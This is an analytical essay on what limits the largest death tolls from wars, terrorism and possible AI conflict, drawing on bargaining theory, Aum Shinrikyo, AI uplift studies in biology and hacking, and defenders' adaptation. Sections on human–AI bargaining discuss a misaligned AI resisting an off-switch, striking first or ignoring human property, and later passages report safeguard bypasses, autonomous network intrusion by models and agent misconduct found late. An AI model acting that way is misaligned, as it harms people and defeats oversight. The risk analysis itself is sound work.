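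Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, from 1864 to 1870, came close to destroying the country. Paraguay, a landlocked buffer between Brazil and Argentina, had survived by playing them off against each other. When both backed the same side in a conflict in Uruguay, Paraguay's leader, Francisco Solano López, feared that they would cut off his country's river route to the sea and then divide the country between them, so he attacked first. By 1866 his offensive had failed and he was willing to negotiate, but Emperor Pedro of Brazil had already ordered his commanders to reject every peace proposal. The war ended only when Brazilian troops hunted López down and killed him. By then Paraguay had probably lost more than half its population.

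López had misjudged Brazil, which had no plan to annex Paraguay. Weisiger argues that this error helped make the war so destructive. The Brazilians could not understand why López had attacked, and concluded that he was aggressive by nature and would break any agreement. Argentina's leaders did want to absorb Paraguay, so they understood his fears better and were more willing to talk. This explanation fits the course of the war, but few of López's statements survive, so his motives must partly be inferred.

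The table gives a rough idea of how much bargaining has reduced deaths. A long, intense war kills 8.6 times as many soldiers as the average war, so if bargaining always failed and every war became long and intense, total battle deaths would rise about ninefold. The true increase would probably be smaller, because many wars stayed small for other reasons, such as the size of the countries involved. The largest wars on record would not necessarily have been larger, since bargaining had already failed in them.

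Even in the worst wars, the killing usually stopped when one side gave up. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Germany and Japan in the Second World War, but did not go on to kill their populations. Living people are useful to a victor as workers, taxpayers and allies. This limit on the largest death tolls would disappear if a victor had no use for the survivors.

### When killing is the aim

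Fearon's argument assumes that fighting itself harms both sides, and he notes that it would fail for states that enjoyed fighting for its own sake. In a genocide, killing the victims is one of the perpetrators' goals, and the victims may have nothing to offer that the perpetrators want more.

Bargaining with the victims does little to limit the death toll of a genocide, which depends on whether the victims can flee or resist, whether outsiders intervene, and how many people the perpetrators want to kill. Nazi Germany deported hundreds of thousands of Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz in 1944, when it was already losing the war. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days, often with machetes and clubs. The killing ended when a rebel army defeated the government.

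### How likely very large wars are

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was much less reassured by the fact that most wars stay small. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline over two centuries in how often wars start, how deadly they are or how readily they escalate. His estimates apply to wars that have already killed 1,000 soldiers:

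| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| As devastating to the combatants as the Iraq war that began in 1990 | About 50% |
| As devastating to the combatants as the First World War | 2% |
| More intense than any international war of the past two centuries | About 1% |

If the world fights 50 such wars in a century, a 1% chance per war gives about a 40% chance of at least one larger than any on record. Braumoeller estimated a chance of about 13% that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. The Second World War's battle deaths were about 0.7% of the people then alive, so this estimate relies on extending the curve beyond the largest war in the data.

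Braumoeller thought leaders end up in huge wars because they don't want to lose, and so make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. In his view, chance alone separates a small war from a huge one. Weisiger, by contrast, thinks the cause of a war strongly affects how large it becomes. Braumoeller told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that escalation was "incredibly understudied".

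*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks how the deadliness of wars changes from year to year, using annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. In each further year of fighting, a war had about a 10% chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. Decreases were about as likely as increases. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, perhaps because a single country runs short of fighters, but large wars between states did not. The paper's simulations without escalation produced too few large wars between states.

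They point out that if fighting mainly resolved disagreements about strength, deaths should tend to fall as a war goes on. They suggest commitment problems may matter more. But their measure needs two consecutive years of fighting, so a war that ends in a settlement drops out of the data. The result is therefore better evidence about wars that continue than about how often fighting leads to peace. The sample also includes only 22 wars between states, so the evidence on those is limited.

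### Bargaining between humans and AIs

A government that uses AI as a weapon still has cities, soldiers and trade to lose, so its enemies can still bargain with it. But AI could make that bargaining harder by increasing the advantage of a surprise attack, changing the balance of power quickly, or making each side's strength harder to judge.

It is less clear whether a misaligned AI would bargain. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AIs that have their own goals and about as much power as humans. He accepts that both sides would lose from a war, but expects them to find it unusually hard to reach and keep a deal.

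Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war, because they have never fought one and a score on a multiple-choice test can't easily be converted into a chance of victory. People may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so see no reason to negotiate with them.

They might also struggle to keep a war limited once it began. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can often build this confidence through limits that matter to both, such as sparing each other's cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human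 cities.

Goldstein suggests creating such limits deliberately, for instance by giving AIs a territory of their own. He also wants to make peace more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), he and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that humans and AIs would otherwise each do best by disabling the other first. With these rights, the two could make many small trades, and over time the gains could add up to more than either would win by fighting.

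Others argue that AIs would do better by trading than by seizing what people own. An AI much more productive than any human could grow rich by selling its work, without risking a war. It might also want to protect property rights because a newer model could one day make it obsolete. Similarly, young workers could take the savings of everyone over 80, but they would then expect the same treatment in old age.

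### Why such a bargain might not last

A fast shift in power is the most direct threat to any deal. In the two-year example, peace was possible when the declining side's chance of winning fell from 70% to 50%, but not when it fell to 10%. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, especially if AIs improve themselves. Humans might then attack while they still could, or an AI that expected this might strike first. Steady growth would leave more room for repeated bargaining, which is one reason Goldstein proposes capping increases in capability.

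Some likely disputes would be over things that change the balance of power, such as whether an AI accepts an off-switch, which would weaken it, or whether humans let it improve itself, which would strengthen it. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Winter War of 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more.

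An AI's promises would also be hard to verify, because good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it would act once it was strong. Humans would struggle to make credible promises too, since a company could retrain the AI and a new government could repeal its rights. Small, repeated trades reduce how much each side risks at a time. But as Fearon says of the gunslingers, repetition does not secure cooperation when one betrayal can eliminate the other side. Trade would therefore be a better safeguard while neither side could win with a single attack.

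Finally, an AI might stop needing people. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war over the $100 prize, and fighting would cost it $1, it would accept no less than $98. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but it would leave humans at most $2. If people needed $5 worth of land and energy to survive, no deal that the AI preferred to war would keep them alive. If human labour were worth another $10 to the AI in peacetime, people could demand up to $12, but they would lose that protection once machines could do the same work more cheaply.

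Property rights might not protect us, because AIs could respect one another's property while agreeing to ignore ours. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs whose power is comparable to humans'. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who would lose too little in the conflict for bargaining to be worthwhile.

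## How far lack of capability has limited human attackers

An attacker may kill few people because he did not want to kill more or because he was unable to. If W is the number of deaths he wants and C is the most he can cause, the death toll is

D = min(W, C)

The historical record contains the number of people attackers killed, but a forecast about AI also depends on whether that number was limited by how many they wanted to kill or how many they could. Suppose two groups each kill 10 people. The first could have killed 200 but only wanted to frighten a government. The second hoped to kill 10,000 and did all it could. If AI made both groups ten times as capable, the first would still kill 10 people and the second would kill 100.

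This uncertainty greatly affects the casualty tail. Suppose that large attacks follow the tail for terrorism, with a survival exponent of 1.4, regardless of what limited their size, and that AI then multiplies C by ten for every attacker. Far enough into the tail, the number of attacks above a given size rises by a factor of (1 − s) + 10^1.4 × s, where s is the share of attacks whose size had been limited only by a lack of capability.

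| Share limited by capability | Increase in attacks above a given size |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 10% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 13 times |
| 100% | 25 times |

The death tolls before AI are identical in all four cases, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which row is right. Attacks by people who wanted mass death are more informative. Their W was very large, so the death tolls indicate what they were able to do.

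### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attacker of this kind is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces it to a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first said that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change apparently followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Leitenberg (2018) writes in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that Asahara hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and bring down the Japanese government.

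Aum had far more resources than most terrorist groups. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and bought a military helicopter. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology at university, and another senior member was a doctor.

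Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993, members of the group tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace, but they appear to have harmed nobody. Several members accidentally breathed in the supposed anthrax and reported no ill effects, and one nearly drowned in a production tank without falling ill.

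Aum had more success with its chemical programme. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it on several occasions, although its attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemicals failed. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 people and injured thousands.

Aum might have killed more than thirteen people with sarin if it had had more time. Leitenberg notes that the sect had produced the sarin hastily, and according to most accounts it attacked to disrupt an expected police raid. Aum's biological attacks are a better test of how far lack of capability limited it, because the sect tried repeatedly to expose large numbers of people and had no evident reason to limit the harm.

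### Why the biological programme failed

Much of what is known about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. The researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early research, thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Leitenberg says more definitely that Aum had only harmless vaccine strains of anthrax, and that its staff were incompetent.

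Bleek argues that even with better strains, Aum would have struggled to grow the organisms, avoid infecting its own members and spread the material effectively. Each of these tasks takes hands-on skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. The programme's head had trained with viruses and lacked this kind of experience with bacteria. According to Leitenberg, the head claimed to have mastered a difficult laboratory technique in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher at a Japanese laboratory had failed at the same technique for six months and had to go to Paris for training.

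Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, partly blames the sect itself for the programme's failure, arguing that a paranoid, violent and fantasy-prone organisation is a poor place for the scientific judgement such a weapon requires. Bleek's account supports him. Aum's members also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines that could cause earthquakes, and tended to lose interest when a project became technically difficult. The mice on which they tested their supposed toxin showed no effects, but the sect sprayed it around Tokyo anyway.

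Police activity also delayed the sect, even though the police did not know about the programme. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

The failures may also have been the early stages of a programme that would eventually have worked. Bleek points out that Aum kept trying after every setback and tried to correct its mistakes. It also moved easily from murdering individuals to attacking crowds. He warns that a more successful attack may follow a failed one, and that another group might be less inept. This is plausible, since Aum's chemical programme did eventually produce a weapon that killed people. But persistence helps only if a group learns from its failures, and Aum, which ignored its own tests, might have kept failing.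 Its record is therefore good evidence that a lack of capability can restrain a rich and murderous group for several years, but not that it would do so indefinitely.

### Other attackers

Leitenberg's review describes several other groups that sought chemical or biological weapons. The table compares them with Aum and with the person who posted anthrax to US politicians and news organisations in 2001.

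| Attacker | Advantages | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological programme | Money, buildings, some scientific training | Dangerous strains, experience with bacteria, sound management | No known human victims |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, biological programme | A refuge and some outside help | A qualified scientist and a dangerous strain | No weapon |
| Al-Abud network in Iraq, chemical programme | Sympathetic businessmen who bought supplies | Competent chemists | No effective weapon |
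| Islamic State, chemical programme | Control of a large city and a substantial income | A good-quality product in quantity | Injuries but no reported deaths |
| Sender of the 2001 anthrax letters | Expert training and access to a leading US biodefence laboratory | Apparently, a wish to kill large numbers | 5 deaths |

The letters are the reverse of the other cases. Leitenberg attributes them to a highly trained researcher, who used only small quantities. The FBI also attributed them to a scientist, but he died before he could stand trial, so his motives remain uncertain. If the attribution is right, the only person on the list with the skill to commit mass murder did not try to.

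The overlap between skill and the wish to kill may therefore matter more than either alone. Suppose 1,000 people want to kill as many others as possible, and one person in 10,000 has the skill to try. If skill and desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI spread the skill to one person in 100 and nobody's motives changed, the expected number would rise to 10.

Al-Qaeda killed far more people with hijacked aircraft than any of these groups did with unconventional weapons, but it lacked the specialist ability to kill many more. Whether AI could supply that ability depends on what the ability requires, which may include knowledge, hands-on skill, a workable plan, labour, and physical access to materials and equipment.

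### Knowledge and laboratory skill

AI has clearly improved how well beginners can do biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

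Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The LLM users also outscored experts who had no AI on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the participants were not using them to full effect. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

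The gain was much smaller in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without LLMs for eight weeks. The models' safety filters were off. The participants used a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no human guidance and had to work out which materials they needed.

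| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Neither difference in the actual results was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with LLMs also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures, and they grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. If Aum's problems included too little time for trial and error, a speed-up like this could help a similar group even if it did not raise the success rate within eight weeks.

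The experts greatly overestimated how many people would finish, with or without AI. But the trial does not refute their estimate of how much AI would help. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the range Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

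Participants' experiences may explain why the laboratory results were weaker. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models also often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which a beginner may not recognise as wrong. Participants who used the models more did not do better.

The two studies used models from the same period, mainly the first half of 2025, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the AI. However, they measured different outcomes in different people, and the on-screen study was small. Both studies are also old by AI standards, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

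Newer models may help attackers more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Such safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of the company's filters, which led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

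### Planning and labour in cyberattacks

AI has lowered the barriers further in hacking, where an attacker can do nearly everything on a computer. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

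By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
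|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Working without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Finding a route that nobody had planted takes planning as well as knowledge. At a few hundred dollars a run, a lone attacker could afford many attempts.

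The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the result does not show someone with the public version could break into a real company.

Tests on real software and hardware also found limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any "elite" ones. Even so, AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI reserves this rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

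Criminals' use of AI has so far been less inventive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI mainly supplied labour in these attacks, making the attackers faster, more persistent and able to operate on a larger scale at lower cost. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

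The NCSC judges in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. If so, easier hacking will mostly produce more theft and extortion, because that is what most hackers want. The few attackers who want to kill would still have to turn control of a computer network into physical harm.

### Physical access

These studies contain no evidence that AI has made dangerous materials much easier to obtain. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and deliberately left out the work of acquiring them. Real attackers have found that work difficult. Al-Qaeda paid a microbiologist to buy equipment and a dangerous strain of anthrax in Europe, but he failed. Aum apparently avoided ordering bacteria from established collections because it feared investigators could trace the purchase.

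When an attacker has to overcome several barriers, the barriers AI doesn't lower limit the benefit of lowering the others. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of acquiring the knowledge it needs, a 10% chance of mastering the laboratory work and a 5% chance of obtaining the materials. If the three are independent, its chance of success is 0.1%. If AI quadruples the first chance and multiplies the second by 1.4, roughly the gains in the two biology studies, the chance of success rises to 0.56%. Even perfect knowledge and skill would raise it only to 5%, the chance of obtaining the materials.

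These figures are only illustrative, since a score on biology questions does not measure the probability that someone could build a weapon. The barriers may also be linked, because a more knowledgeable group might find a substitute for a material it could not buy, and a group with a well-equipped laboratory could practise until its skills improved.

AI might do less for a group like Aum than these figures suggest. Aum's members could have learned from an AI model that their material was harmless, but the results in mice had already given them good reason to think so. Better advice would help a disciplined group more than one whose leader decides what counts as success.

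### Whether AI systems are themselves limited by capability

A misaligned AI that has never caused a catastrophe may be unwilling or merely unable to cause one, and the same is true of a terrorist group with a low death toll. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument began with a claim about capability, that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.

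In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

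Those limits are hard to measure. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritise. But METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what it could do.

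METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capability is limited, METR's low-risk finding cannot be extended to more capable models.

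## How defenders adapt and cut off the largest attacks

An attacker who is able and willing to kill many people may still get only a few chances to use any one method. After an attack succeeds, defenders can study it and block the next one, forcing the attacker to switch methods. This limits how deadly a method can become with practice, but not how deadly it can be the first time it is used.

### How a method wears out

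Suppose attackers improve a method as they use it. The first attack kills 10 people and each later one kills three times as many as the one before, but after every attack defenders have a chance of blocking the method for good. The table compares defenders whose chance is always 50% with defenders who respond harder to deadlier attacks, and whose chances after the first five attacks are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%.

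| Death toll | Chance a method gets that far, constant response | Chance a method gets that far, growing response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 80% |
| 90 | 25% | 48% |
| 270 | 13% | 19% |
| 810 | 6% | 4% |
| 2,430 | 3% | 0.2% |

With the constant response, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people halves each time that number triples, which is a power law with a survival exponent of 0.63. With the growing response, moderately deadly attacks are more common but the largest ones nearly disappear, so the tail is truncated.

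This protection fails if a method is very deadly from the start. Suppose one new method in a hundred kills 2,430 people the first time anyone uses it. The chance that a method ever reaches that toll then rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and in five out of six such cases defenders have no earlier attack to learn from. Blocked attackers may also switch to other methods, and a group that tried ten would have about an 11% chance of reaching that toll at least once.

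### Hijackings before and after metal detectors

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized more than 130 US aircraft. Many wanted to go to Cuba, others wanted a ransom, and few killed anyone. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers for weapons. The economist William Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, counted 11 hijackings from 1973 to 1976. He estimated that without screening, and with hijackers no more likely to be caught than in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more. A 1973 agreement in which Cuba promised to prosecute or return hijackers probably helped too.

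Some terrorists switched methods. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a model where a change in one type of attack could affect the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations increased.

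Kidnappings and assassinations usually kill few people, so this shift had little effect on the largest death tolls. Bombs in luggage were far deadlier, and passenger metal detectors could not stop them. One destroyed an Air India flight in 1985, killing 329 people, and another killed 270 at Lockerbie in 1988. Bombers had destroyed airliners before 1973, so passenger screening may not have caused these attacks.

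The attacks of 11 September 2001 exploited what airlines had learned from earlier hijackings. Most hijackers had wanted hostages, so airlines trained crews to cooperate until the plane landed. This was good advice for those hijackings, but not for one in which the hijackers intended to crash the plane.

The new method began to fail within 80 minutes of the first aircraft hitting the World Trade Center at 8:46. Passengers on a fourth plane, which had left late, heard about the other attacks by telephone and fought their hijackers. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03, killing everyone on board, but did not reach its target.

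Airlines then reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers no longer assumed they would survive by staying in their seats. No hijacker has since flown an airliner into a building, although the campaign against al-Qaeda may also explain this. Attackers tried bombs in a shoe in 2001, in drinks bottles in 2006 and in underwear in 2009. All three plots failed, and each led airports to add new checks, so defenders learned about these methods without losing a plane. But the reinforced doors also made it possible for a Germanwings co-pilot to lock the captain out in 2015 and crash the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

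Security measures after 2001 seem to have changed the mix of attacks more than their number. In *After 9/11* (2005), Enders and Sandler found little change in the number of international attacks. Hostage-takings, which are complicated to organise, became a smaller share of all attacks, while bombings became a larger share of the deadly ones. The study covered only a few years after 2001.

### The pace of attacks as a race

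Attackers learn as well. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported in *Science* that the time between a group's early fatal attacks is a strong indicator of how quickly later ones will follow. They studied insurgents in provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, and terrorist groups worldwide. Their preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, uses a formula that economists apply to factory workers who get faster with practice:

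τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τₙ is the nth gap between days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, τ₁ is the first gap, and b measures how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days, the hundredth is 100 days when b = 0, 10 days when b = 0.5, and one day when b = 1.

Johnson and colleagues explain b as the result of a race between insurgents and the military. The insurgents' lead grows when they find a new tactic and shrinks when the military counters it, and a larger lead means more frequent fatal days. If the military counters every advance at once, the lead stays near zero and so does b. If it never adapts, the lead grows steadily and b is 1. If each side is equally likely to make the next gain, the lead behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. Its typical size after n tosses grows with the square root of n, so b is 0.5.

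The estimates for individual provinces were scattered around 0.5, and a few were above 1. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse, which fits the model if the military was ahead there. In Iraq, the gaps began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops in 2007.

The model is hard to refute because some version of the race can produce almost any value of b. In the preprint, provinces with a longer first gap also had a higher b, along the line b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25. On that line, first gaps of 30, 100 and 300 days lead to tenth gaps of 24, 27 and 30 days, respectively. Part of this relationship may come from the fitting method, because when points are scattered, a fitted curve that starts too high also tends to fall too steeply.

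The bigger problem for the casualty tail is that the formula describes only how often attacks kill, so a day with one death counts the same as a day with fifty. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014), a study of US drone strikes, has some evidence about severity. The targets could not shoot the drones down, but they used vehicles less after strikes on vehicles peaked in 2011, which may have limited the damage per strike.

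### When both sides invest more

AI could speed up both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens when both sides increase their efforts. In their models, these increases help the attacker at first and the defender later.

In one model, an invader attacks a border with ten crossing points, each with room for one attacking division. The defender spreads his forces evenly across the points, and the invader loses two soldiers for every defender at the points he attacks. If each side has one division, the defender has only a tenth of a division at each point, so the invader can send his whole division to one point and get 80% of it through. If each side has two divisions, 1.2 divisions get through. If each side has five, half a division guards every point and nobody gets through, so the invader no longer gains by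 concentrating his forces.

The other model concerns software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. Each of the attacker's finds has a D/N chance of being one that the defender also found, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With 1,000 flaws in total, if each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 usable ones. This rises to 250 when each finds 500, then falls back to 90 when each finds 900. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than this.

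Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated searches for software flaws could help either attackers or defenders in the short run. In the long run, the searches should clearly help defenders if they can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. This result depends on attackers having a finite number of openings, so it may never apply to targets as numerous as a city's crowded places.

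### What defenders need in order to learn

Defenders can adapt only if the early attacks leave them able to respond. A country can rebuild its security system after losing four aircraft, but an attack that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. Every attack in the historical record left survivors who could change the defences, so anyone forecasting from that record assumes that future attacks will too.

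Defenders also need time to adapt. The hijackers of 2001 seized their planes within a short period, and only the passengers on the delayed flight learned enough to resist. Attackers can therefore act before defenders adapt by coordinating many attacks, even when no single attack is very large.

Finally, defenders need to know what happened. If investigators mistake an attack for an accident or a natural outbreak, they may strengthen the wrong defences. The same applies to misaligned AI. OpenAI took several months to discover some of its agents' misconduct, which delayed any attempt to prevent a repeat.

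### Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

Software security has recently tested these conditions on a large scale. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 new security flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of these flaws with AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

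The share of flaws that were exploited held steady while the total doubled, so the number exploited still roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. But the comparison is rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. The number recorded has grown partly because more organisations can now register flaws, and the number exploited leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

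The low share helps defenders, who can fix the most dangerous flaws first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to consider a flaw's severity score along with whether attackers are already using it and how exposed their own systems are. They may have little time to do so, because 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

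Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives companies and researchers access to its models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's analysis of the project's public list. By 2 November, the list marked 217 flaws as fixed, while 4,866 others had gone to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that Anthropic had reported nearly 12,000 more findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

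People have to check what the models find, which takes time. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

VulnCheck's figures probably understate the repair work, because the public list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The number of fixes has also risen. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

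Slow repairs could undo the optimistic result in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. If defenders instead fix only a share f of the flaws they find, and each side finds x of the N flaws, the attacker has x × (N − fx) / N usable ones. When f is below one half, this number keeps rising until both sides have found everything. With 1,000 flaws and f at 12%, the attacker ends up with 880. More searching would then help the defence only if repairs also sped up. A fix also protects only the users who install it. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, as *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in October.

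So far, attackers have exploited few of the software flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck counted 442 registered flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and attackers had exploited only two of them. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

### The PHP emergency

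In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass attempts began soon after the fixes came out.

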